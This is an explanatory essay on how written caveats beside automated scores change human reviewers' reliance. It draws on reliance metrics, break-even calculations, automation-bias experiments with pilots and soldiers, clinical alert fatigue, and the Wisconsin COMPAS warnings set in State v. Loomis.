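# How written caveats change reviewers' reliance on automated scores

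## What a caveat is meant to do, and how its effect is measured

An automated score is a rating, probability, label or recommendation that software produces about a case a person will decide. Banks use such scores for loans, hospitals for diagnoses, and courts for decisions about release. A score often comes with a caveat, a written statement of some limit on its accuracy, fairness or proper use, for example that the system can make mistakes, that it performs worse for some groups, or that nobody should treat its output as proof. The reviewer is the person who sees the case and the score and then makes or recommends the decision. Organisations keep a reviewer largely so that someone can override the score when it is wrong, and the caveat is meant to remind the reviewer that the score can be wrong.

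For example, a travel insurer might receive a claim for a lost suitcase. Software compares the claim with past ones and labels it "fraud risk: high". Below the label, a caveat in small grey type reads "This score is generated automatically and may be inaccurate." The claims handler has a receipt, an airline report and about ten minutes to decide whether to pay. An honest customer loses money if she follows a wrong label, and the insurer pays a fraudulent claim if she dismisses a correct one. The caveat is meant to protect the honest customer, but it appears whether the label is right or wrong.

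### Two opposite errors, three kinds of caveat

Reliance is how far the reviewer's decision moves towards the score, regardless of what she thinks of the software. Over-reliance means following a wrong score, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means following the right scores and rejecting the wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it, even when available evidence contradicts it. Much of the early work on it concerned pilots. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's output, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the person. The same people can show both tendencies. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), participants estimated the number of people in photographs. They adjusted their estimates more towards advice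 labelled as an algorithm's than towards advice labelled as the average guess of a crowd, but they also discounted bad advice more sharply when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

Most caveats, such as "may be inaccurate", give the handler a reason to follow the label less and no reason to follow it more. That is a useful correction for handlers who accept every label, but it gives those who already ignore labels a justification for doing so.

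Caveats differ in how much information they contain. A general caveat is the same for every case, such as "this system can make mistakes". An accuracy statement gives a figure for how often the system is right or wrong overall, such as "in tests, one label in five was wrong". A case-level caveat appears or changes with the case to indicate that its score is less certain, as in "few past claims resemble this one".

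These kinds of text affect different beliefs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the reviewer's prior belief about how often the score is right from her posterior belief about whether it is right in this case, given what she can see of it. An accuracy statement can correct the prior belief. A general caveat can shift it, but without a number she has to guess by how much. Neither contains information about the suitcase itself, so for that she needs a case-level caveat or her own look at the evidence.

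### What researchers record

The easiest way to measure a caveat's effect is with a questionnaire. Researchers ask reviewers how far they trust the system, or whether they would use it again, and compare answers with and without the caveat. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a language-model chat interface for industrial tasks, uses a measure of this type called "intended reliance", defined as participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions.

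People's stated trust in a system may not match how they use it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat trust as an attitude to the whole system and point out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. A handler with forty claims in her queue can distrust the fraud label and follow it anyway. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A fall in stated trust after a caveat is therefore some evidence that people took the text in, but very little evidence about their decisions.

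The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the score. It measures behaviour, but it includes agreement that the score did not cause. Suppose the handler gets 80% of claims right without the software, the software also gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 64 claims out of 100 and both wrong on 4. Since there are only two possible answers, she will agree with the score on 68 claims out of 100 without seeing it. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only disagreements. They define the reliance level as the probability that a reviewer adopts the score when it differs from her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction, because we cannot infer reliance when the first decision and the score already match.

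To know where the two differ, a researcher must record a decision before the score appears. The switch rate is then the share of cases in which the reviewer changes her first decision after seeing the score. It still leaves out whether the change was a good one. If the researcher also knows the truth, every disagreement in a two-way decision falls under one of four headings, here with the names that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives them:

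| First decision | Score | Reviewer keeps her decision | Reviewer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of upper-row cases in which the reviewer keeps her initial judgement. Relative AI reliance is the share of lower-row cases in which she switches. An effective caveat would raise relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance.

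Researchers define these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Suppose the handler's first answer is wrong, the score is wrong too, and she keeps her answer. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments use definitions that count this as over-reliance, although the score may not have influenced her. Another ten use the switching scheme, which leaves the case out. Definitions of the same term can also differ. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, the Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu count every acceptance of a right output as correct AI reliance, even when the user already had the right answer. Two experiments that report "over-reliance" may have measured different quantities, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing them.

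Recording a first decision also changes the situation. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for one at least some of the time, but *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that in much real use the recommendation comes upfront and nobody has to commit to an independent view. This matters because of anchoring, the influence of a number already seen on a later estimate, which persists even when people know the number is uninformative. In the two-step experiment the anchor is likely to be the reviewer's own first answer, while at the insurer it is the fraud label, which the handler sees as soon as she opens the file. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how strongly a score influences reviewers in ordinary work, and so how much influence a caveat has to overcome. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were also novices, often crowd workers doing tasks outside their own line of work.

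### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the handler values a lost jacket at 40 pounds and the software's figure is 80. If she settles on 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. If she reads a caveat beside the figure and moves only to 50, the weight is 10 / 40 = 0.25, so her reliance is half what it was without the caveat. The drop in weight doesn't show whether her estimate improved, because the caveat brought her closer to the truth if the jacket was worth 45 pounds but took her further away if it was worth 75.

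*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effects from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would mean a weight of 0.5, so people on the whole keep too much of their own first answer. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible explanations: people anchor on their first estimate, and they know their own reasons for it but not the adviser's.

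The meta-analysis also includes something close to a general test of caveats, because many of the experiments varied how they described the adviser. Only this description remained a predictor of weight when tested alongside the others. Participants gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose description suggested low quality, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.48 to those whose description suggested high quality. A caveat corresponds to the difference between neutral and low, which is only 0.05, compared with 0.11 between neutral and high. Even that small difference is uncertain, since Bailey and colleagues report a p-value of 0.037 for it in one regression but treat the two conditions as no different in their discussion. Many of these advisers were supposed to be novices, experts or fellow participants, so the figures are a rough guide at best to how people respond to software.

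The measure has two weaknesses. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers also usually set the weight to zero when someone moves away from the advice, so a caveat that pushed people away from the score would look the same as one that led them to ignore it.

### Why less reliance is not the same as better decisions

In the earlier choice between paying and refusing, suppose the score is right for 80 of 100 claims. The handler cannot tell when it is wrong, so she follows it 90% of the time either way. Her decision is correct when she follows a right score or rejects a wrong one. She follows 72 of the 80 right scores and rejects 2 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. Adding a caveat could affect her in two ways.

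| | Right scores followed | Wrong scores followed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 90% | 90% | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Caveat cuts following across the board | 70% | 70% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| Caveat cuts following mainly on wrong scores | 85% | 50% | 68 + 10 = 78 |
| Reviewer accepts every score | 100% | 100% | 80 + 0 = 80 |

The across-the-board cut reduces the number of correct decisions by twelve. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when a reviewer cannot tell right scores from wrong ones, and the score is right more than half the time, her accuracy rises linearly with how often she follows it. With this score, she makes six fewer correct decisions per hundred for every ten percentage points by which the caveat lowers her rate of following it.

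Without the caveat, the handler makes 26 mistakes, whereas she would have made only 20 by following every score. But 18 of the 26 are wrong scores that she followed, so an auditor would diagnose over-reliance, and it is easy to see why someone would still add the caveat. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments. People with software do worse than the software alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet most of their losses come from accepting its errors. The usual tests for excessive reliance do not resolve the contradiction. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three, one of which is whether people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. The handler fails this test because she accepts 90% of the scores and only 80% are right. After the across-the-board cut lowers her acceptance rate to 70%, she passes, but she decides twelve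 more claims wrongly.

In the selective case her overall rate of following falls from 90% to 78% (68 right scores and 10 wrong ones), and accuracy rises to 78%. Had she reached the same rate by cutting back on right and wrong scores in equal proportion, accuracy would have fallen to about 67%. The rate of following alone cannot distinguish these cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Accuracy alone is not enough either. Schoeffer and colleagues construct two imaginary interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by lowering the rate of following from 50% to 30% and the other by raising it to 90%. A trial of a caveat therefore has to report both accuracy and the rate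 of following, preferably with separate rates for right and wrong scores.

### The break-even condition

The condition for a caveat to help takes a few lines to derive. Let the score be right with probability p. Before the caveat the reviewer follows right scores at rate r and wrong scores at rate w, so her accuracy is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − w).

The caveat lowers following by a on right scores and by b on wrong ones. Accuracy becomes

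p(r − a) + (1 − p)(1 − w + b),

and the change is (1 − p)b − pa. Accuracy rises only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa, or put differently, if b is more than p / (1 − p) times a. The starting rates r and w drop out. At p = 0.8 the multiple is four: the drop on wrong scores must be more than four times the drop on right ones. In the table, the even cut has a and b both at 0.2 and loses twelve points, while the selective cut has a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, a multiple of eight, and gains four.

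The more accurate the score, the more a caveat must reduce reliance on wrong scores, relative to right ones, to break even. The reduction on wrong scores must be one and a half times as large for a score that is right 60% of the time, nine times as large at 90%, and 19 times as large at 95%. If a score is right 95% of the time and a reviewer follows it 90% of the time, a caveat that lowers her reliance on right scores by five percentage points cannot break even, even if she stops following every wrong one. A caveat that lowers reliance equally on right and wrong scores improves decisions only if the score is right less than half the time.

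Breaking even is also a modest target. The selective caveat brings the handler to 78, but the insurer would get 80 by accepting every label without her. She beats the software only if she rejects more wrong scores than right ones, and here she rejects ten wrong scores and twelve right ones. If she had kept following 90% of the right scores while still rejecting ten wrong ones, she would have reached 82.

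Two things can move the threshold. One is how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that four in five of the claims the software marks as fraud are fraudulent, and that the insurer considers refusing an honest customer four times as bad as paying a cheat. A caveat then does no net harm if it makes reviewers follow correct and incorrect fraud marks less often by the same proportion. Many people who write caveats probably have a judgement like this in mind. It is defensible, but it needs to be stated.

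The other is where the caveat appears, because the condition applies to each group of cases separately. Suppose a case-level caveat marks 20 of the 100 claims, and the score is right in only 6 of those and in 74 of the other 80. The handler still follows 90% of unmarked scores, but only 10% of marked ones. She now gets about 80 claims right instead of 74, even if she can't tell a good score from a bad one herself. This gain depends on the software marking the right claims, which the caveat's wording can't ensure.

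Guo and colleagues make the same separation in their measure of performance, which compares the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who chooses, case by case, between the reviewer's own judgement and the score. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the score at the wrong overall rate, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, whatever the overall rate. A general caveat can do little to reduce discrimination loss unless it prompts the reviewer to check. *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an experiment on the role that AI plays in a decision, reports a similar pattern. People who worked with an AI cast as a devil's advocate accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones than people who received plain recommendations. The added friction changed which mistakes they made, and whether they did better overall depended on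 how good the AI was.

One objection to scoring reliance this way is that following a wrong answer can still be a reasonable decision. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that later proves wrong, their reliance is inappropriate when judged by outcome but sensible when judged by strategy. This objection holds for a single decision. But a caveat affects many decisions, and a strategy that gets more of them wrong is hard to justify unless the mistakes it avoids are the more serious ones.

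### The steps between the text and the decision

A caveat produces the selective pattern only if the reviewer notices it, understands it, believes it, applies it to the case in front of her and then carries out a check she is able to make. Each step can fail separately.

Reviewers may not notice a caveat that reads the same on the fortieth claim of the day as on the first. If they do notice it, they may not understand how often the score is wrong, because "may be inaccurate" fits a system that errs on one claim in a thousand as well as one that errs on one in three. Believing the caveat means adjusting how much weight they give the score, as well as agreeing that it can be wrong. Correct information about an adviser does not automatically lead people to give the advice the right weight. In one experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received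 explicit information about both their own and the adviser's attributes. They adjusted to it, but across the experiments people kept favouring their own judgement without good reason and missed, on average, 13% of the possible gain in accuracy.

A reviewer applies the caveat when she goes from "one label in five is wrong" to "this label is probably wrong", but the figure alone does not justify that step. If she knows only that four labels in five are right, she should accept every one. The accuracy statement gives her a reason to examine a case, but any evidence that its label is wrong has to come from the case itself.

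The reviewer still needs a way to check the score, which no caveat provides. Passi and colleagues treat the effort of verification as a main barrier to appropriate reliance. Their example is software that reports whether a maze has a way through. The user must solve the maze to verify a yes or no, but can check the answer at a glance if the software draws the path. The claims handler can phone the airline if she has time, but nobody can yet confirm a score that forecasts what someone will do next year.

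Suppose, for illustration, that four in five reviewers get past each step and that the steps are independent. Then about a third get through all five. The outcome for the other two thirds depends on which step they fail. Those who never notice the caveat go on as before, so a and b are both zero and nothing is lost. Those who notice, understand and believe it, but cannot tell which cases it applies to or have no means of checking, can respond only by following the score less often in all cases. With the score in the example, a handler who never reads the grey sentence gets 74 claims right, while a colleague who believes it, has no way to check, and reduces how often she follows the score to 70% gets 62.

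## Telling operators that a detection aid makes mistakes

Some of the oldest evidence on caveats comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Experimenters told participants that a cockpit monitor or a target detector could be wrong, then counted how often they followed it anyway. Unlike the claims handler, participants in the cockpit experiments could check the aid against reliable instruments on the same screen. If they still followed wrong outputs, it was not because they had no way to check them.

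### A fallible monitor in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design in detail. The report distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite other evidence. Errors of commission are therefore a form of over-reliance.

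Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

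The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The participants remembered the caveat. Only three of the 40 said afterwards that the aid was completely reliable, and on average the group thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the participants' prior belief about the aid was too pessimistic, yet they still accepted most of its wrong instructions.

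Students who gave higher estimates of the aid's failures made fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44, if the labels in Skitka's table are right (her text describes the opposite relation). This is weak evidence that doubting the aid prevents errors, because Skitka collected the estimates at the end, and students who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's failures and so reported more of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

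Over all 100 events in Skitka's report, students with the aid did better than those without it, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the comparison between aided and unaided volunteers as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Of the eleven or so events that the aided students got wrong on average, they followed a wrong instruction on about four, the aid had missed two or three, and the aid had been right on five. A caveat strong enough to make students ignore the aid would have put them in the position of the group without the aid, which got about 16 events wrong.

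The experiment can't show the caveat's effect, because every student with the aid heard it. Without it, they might have followed five of the six wrong instructions. But the experiment does show that people can believe and remember a clear general caveat and still rely on the aid far too much, even when they could see the correct answer at a glance.

### Prompts to verify, and training about the bias

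Skitka's next experiment varied the warning. The 144 student participants formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. All heard that the aid was good but not perfect. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction the aid gave, which is close to a caveat printed beside a score. Skitka also varied the training, giving each crew one of three kinds.

| What the training told participants | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
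|---|---|
| They can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people with such aids tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect. With 48 crews on each side and the spread that Skitka reports, the margin of error on the prompt's effect is roughly three quarters of an instruction either way, so the prompt may still have a small benefit. Only the training that described the two errors significantly reduced commission errors. None of the measures changed the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their journal paper on two-person crews that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

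One plausible reason is that seeing a wrong instruction on the screen can remind a trained operator to look at the gauge, whereas nothing appears when the aid misses an event. A caveat attached to a score has the same limit. The sentence under "fraud risk: high" may prompt the handler to look again at that claim, but it cannot help with a fraudulent claim that the software never marked.

Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Their training took place before the flights and explained how to avoid the errors, so it was much more than a line of text. Skitka counted only errors of omission and commission, so it is unclear whether these crews also rejected more right instructions. On average, they followed 1.25 fewer wrong instructions than crews with the ordinary training. They would have ended up worse off if the training had also led them to reject just two right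 ones.

Holding people accountable for their decisions is another common remedy. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested it with professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the aid more often and made fewer errors. However, this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

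In one simulator study, pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had never been there. In another, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off, although these pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Reviewers who are asked whether they check a score before following it may therefore give a sincere but wrong answer.

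### When an explanation of errors raises reliance

Telling people why an automated aid makes mistakes led them to rely on it more in experiments by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003). *The role of trust in automation reliance* describes three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used the aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the task and the results that led up to these studies. Students saw about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, a nearby army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier, camouflaged to some degree. The experimenters said that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. It then showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students could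 take as long as they liked to answer, but the photograph was gone, so unlike the students in the cockpit task, they had nothing to check the aid against.

In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students were wrong in 27% of cases where the aid was wrong and in 13% of cases where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was the greater problem whatever the aid's accuracy. Those rates are estimates from a statistical model, but if we take them at face value, the conclusion depends on whether we compare error rates or total errors. With the 90% aid, a student judging 100 photographs would accept a wrong answer about three times and reject a right one about twelve times. Over-reliance produces more errors in total only when the aid is right less than about two thirds of the time.

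The order of events mattered a great deal. In related experiments, students gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. At the end, they chose whether their reward of cafeteria coupons would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Among students who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought it fairer to be rewarded for their own work, a reason that no statement about accuracy would address.

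In the 2003 studies, students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. With the explanation, students trusted and relied on the aid more, including when its performance did not warrant it.

An explanation of this sort might be that the routine detects contrasts and that a shadow can produce the same contrast as a soldier. A student who has just seen the aid mark an empty hillside can then account for the mistake, and no longer takes it as a sign that the whole routine is broken. But the explanation doesn't include how often shadows cause mistakes, and it applies equally well to a good aid and a bad one. Suppose the student is right 75% of the time by herself and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is 90% accurate, it is right in three out of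 four disagreements, and she should usually defer to it. If it is 60% accurate, it is right in only one out of three. An explanation that makes her defer more often therefore helps her with the first aid and harms her with the second.

The result of the 2003 studies may not fully apply to claims handlers. The explanation restored trust that participants had lost after seeing the aid make errors, but a claims handler who seldom learns which labels were wrong has not lost trust in this way. The participants were also students who had less than a second to look at each picture, so they could not have used the explanation to identify photographs with misleading shadows. A handler who reads "this score is often wrong when receipts are missing" can check whether receipts are missing, so the caveat may inform her about the case as well as reassure her.

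Still, the finding undermines an assumption behind many caveats, namely that any text about errors makes readers more cautious. Describing a system's weaknesses candidly can also make the system seem well understood.

### Disclosing the aid's reliability

People who are told only that an aid is imperfect have to guess how often it errs. Before students in one of the soldier experiments began, the experimenters told them that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 photographs. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, students who expected an automated aid predicted about 14 errors on average, an accuracy of 93%. Those who expected to see another participant's answers were given the same caution and predicted about 46. The students evidently interpreted "not perfect" according to what they already thought of computers and people.

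Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to give users a figure for an aid's reliability. A combat identification aid sends a signal from a soldier's rifle to a possible target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder isn't working. In a simulation with 24 participants, the experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants what it was.

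They measured reliance through response bias, the signal detection theory term for how much evidence a person requires before choosing one answer over the other. Suppose that a share p of "unknown" targets are hostile and, unrealistically, that shooting a friend is only as bad as sparing an enemy. A soldier who knows p can work out how far to move his threshold. He should treat the target as hostile if what he sees is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If half of unknown targets are hostile, the threshold is 1 and he should judge only by what he sees. If 80% are hostile, it falls to 0.25, so he should treat the target as hostile unless it looks more than four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy.

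Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who didn't. Reliance correlated with participants' trust in the aid, but not with their beliefs about its reliability. Later work by the same group also suggests that disclosure can increase reliance. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands said that when participants learned in which direction a target detector was biased, they became more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased. It is harder to judge from his summary whether moving with the bias helped them.

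An overall reliability figure stays the same whether the aid is performing well or badly. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested something closer to a case-level caveat. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

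Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Since the comparison group already had an accuracy statement, the benefit came from seeing the aid's confidence at that moment. This fits the earlier calculation for marked and unmarked claims, provided the aid is more confident when it is more likely to be right. Unlike someone deciding an insurance claim, the pilots could also feel within seconds whether the aircraft was responding.

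*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency about an automated adviser made people's use of it more accurate, but feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not.

### Being told of failures and experiencing them

All these participants learned about errors from an experimenter or a display. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared being told about errors with experiencing them first-hand. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some had encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only heard that the aid could fail.

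The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each participant looked at. Participants generally checked too little, but those who had experienced failures checked significantly more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked the least. Experiencing failures did not eliminate these errors, and the study had too few participants (24) and wrong diagnoses to estimate reliably how much it reduced them.

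A description seems to teach people only a fact about the system, whereas a failure during training also shows them what a wrong output looks like and how they might have caught it. But experiencing failures can also make people rely less on the aid when it is right. The students who watched their aid miss soldiers came to distrust it even when it performed better than they did. In terms of the break-even condition, their reliance on right answers fell too.

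People can also over-rely on an aid after experiencing its mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third. The automation was right a constant 87.5% of the time for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others, and both groups over-relied on it. Participants whose automation switched between the two levels every ten minutes relied on it appropriately. People may stop noticing failures that occur at a constant rate, even a high one. In a second experiment, people who had only the automated task to watch did not over-rely on it, which suggests that the other tasks contributed to the over-reliance. A handler with a full queue is more like the participants with three tasks.

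The same report summarises experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days, with one part that failed periodically. Participants could hand each part to the automation or control it themselves. Once they had settled on one or the other, they rarely switched within a session, even after failures.

Feedback is the easiest form of experience for organisations to supply, and it can correct both errors. When Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce showed students, either after each photograph or at the end, that the aid was doing better than they were, fewer students ignored it. To give such feedback, an organisation needs to learn the right answers while the reviewer still remembers the case.

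### Alarm fatigue and text that never changes

Most experiments last an hour or two, while a working reviewer may see the same caveat thousands of times. The closest long-run evidence concerns alarms and clinical alerts. People begin to ignore an alarm that has often been false, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues mention disasters that followed when people ignored warning signals they distrusted, and Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems.

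When a hospital doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the prescribing software shows an alert, which the doctor can heed or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A high override rate therefore does not prove that doctors are careless, because some systems produce alerts that doctors are right to dismiss.

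In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what causes alert fatigue in clinicians. Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly when the alerts repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. The number of alerts and their repetition appear to matter more than how long the system has been in use.

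Written warnings also lose people's attention quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process visual information fell sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, does not require false alarms. It should affect a grey sentence under a fraud label at least as much as a security warning, since the sentence doesn't interrupt people and a security warning usually does.

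The cry-wolf effect applies less well to written caveats. An alarm signals that something is wrong now, and people find out when it isn't. A general caveat means only that the score may be wrong, which is true every time, so no case can prove it false. But the handler can learn that acting on the caveat seldom reveals an error. If the label is right on 80 claims out of 100, a careful check will confirm it four times out of five. A more accurate score gives her even less reason to keep checking.

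Users also have to respond to alerts, and the software records their responses, which is how researchers know the override rates. Reviewers don't have to click on a general caveat, so they can stop reading it without leaving any trace, and the organisation may go on counting it as a safeguard. A handler who ignores a general caveat merely goes back to deciding as she did without it, whereas ignoring a correct alert may lead a doctor to harm a patient she could have protected.

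Case-level caveats behave much more like alarms, since each one singles out a case and may be unnecessary. In the earlier example, 20 of the insurer's 100 claims had wrong labels. The software marked 20 claims, and 14 of those had wrong labels, so a mark was worth heeding. If its designers make it mark 60 claims in order to miss fewer errors, it catches 18 of the 20 wrong labels but also marks 42 correct ones. A handler who still follows only 10% of marked labels and 90% of the rest then decides about 55 claims correctly, compared with 74 if she ignores the marks and follows 90% of all labels. She will probably learn to ignore the marks, and she will be right to, but she will also miss the warnings on the 18 wrong labels.

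Telling people how trustworthy an alarm is can slow this decline. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research by Bliss and colleagues in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. The equivalent for a case-level caveat would be to state how often marked scores are wrong, provided that the rate is high enough to justify interrupting the reviewer.

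## The warnings Wisconsin requires on criminal risk scores

Since July 2016, a Wisconsin judge who sees a COMPAS risk score before sentencing must also see a written list of the software's limits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set this rule in *State v. Loomis* (2016), and it binds every trial court and intermediate appeals court in the state, as *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes. The court explained what it expected the list to achieve, and researchers have since tested the warnings on people judging past cases.

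### How the score entered a sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and under a plea agreement he admitted only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing. The judge ordered a presentence report describing Loomis's background, and it came with a COMPAS assessment.

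COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. From a person's criminal file and an interview, the software produces three bars, each scored from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A high bar means the person resembles a group of people who have often reoffended. All three of Loomis's bars were high.

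The presentence report already contained a caveat telling the judge that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation because he thought the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment together indicated an extremely high risk. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

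Ruling out probation is very close to deciding whether someone goes to prison, which is the use that the caveat excluded. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge replied that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced what he saw in the rest of the file. That is plausible, since the file listed twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody from parole. But he hadn't recorded a decision before he saw the score, and the pilots who "remembered" cues that were never there show how unreliable people's accounts of their own decisions can be. We can't tell from his account how much the score influenced him, if at all.

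### Why the court chose warnings over a ban

Loomis appealed on due process grounds, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its calculation secret, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record on the COMPAS report, and that a judge who weighs the score alongside other evidence still gives an individual sentence. It also reasoned that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women.

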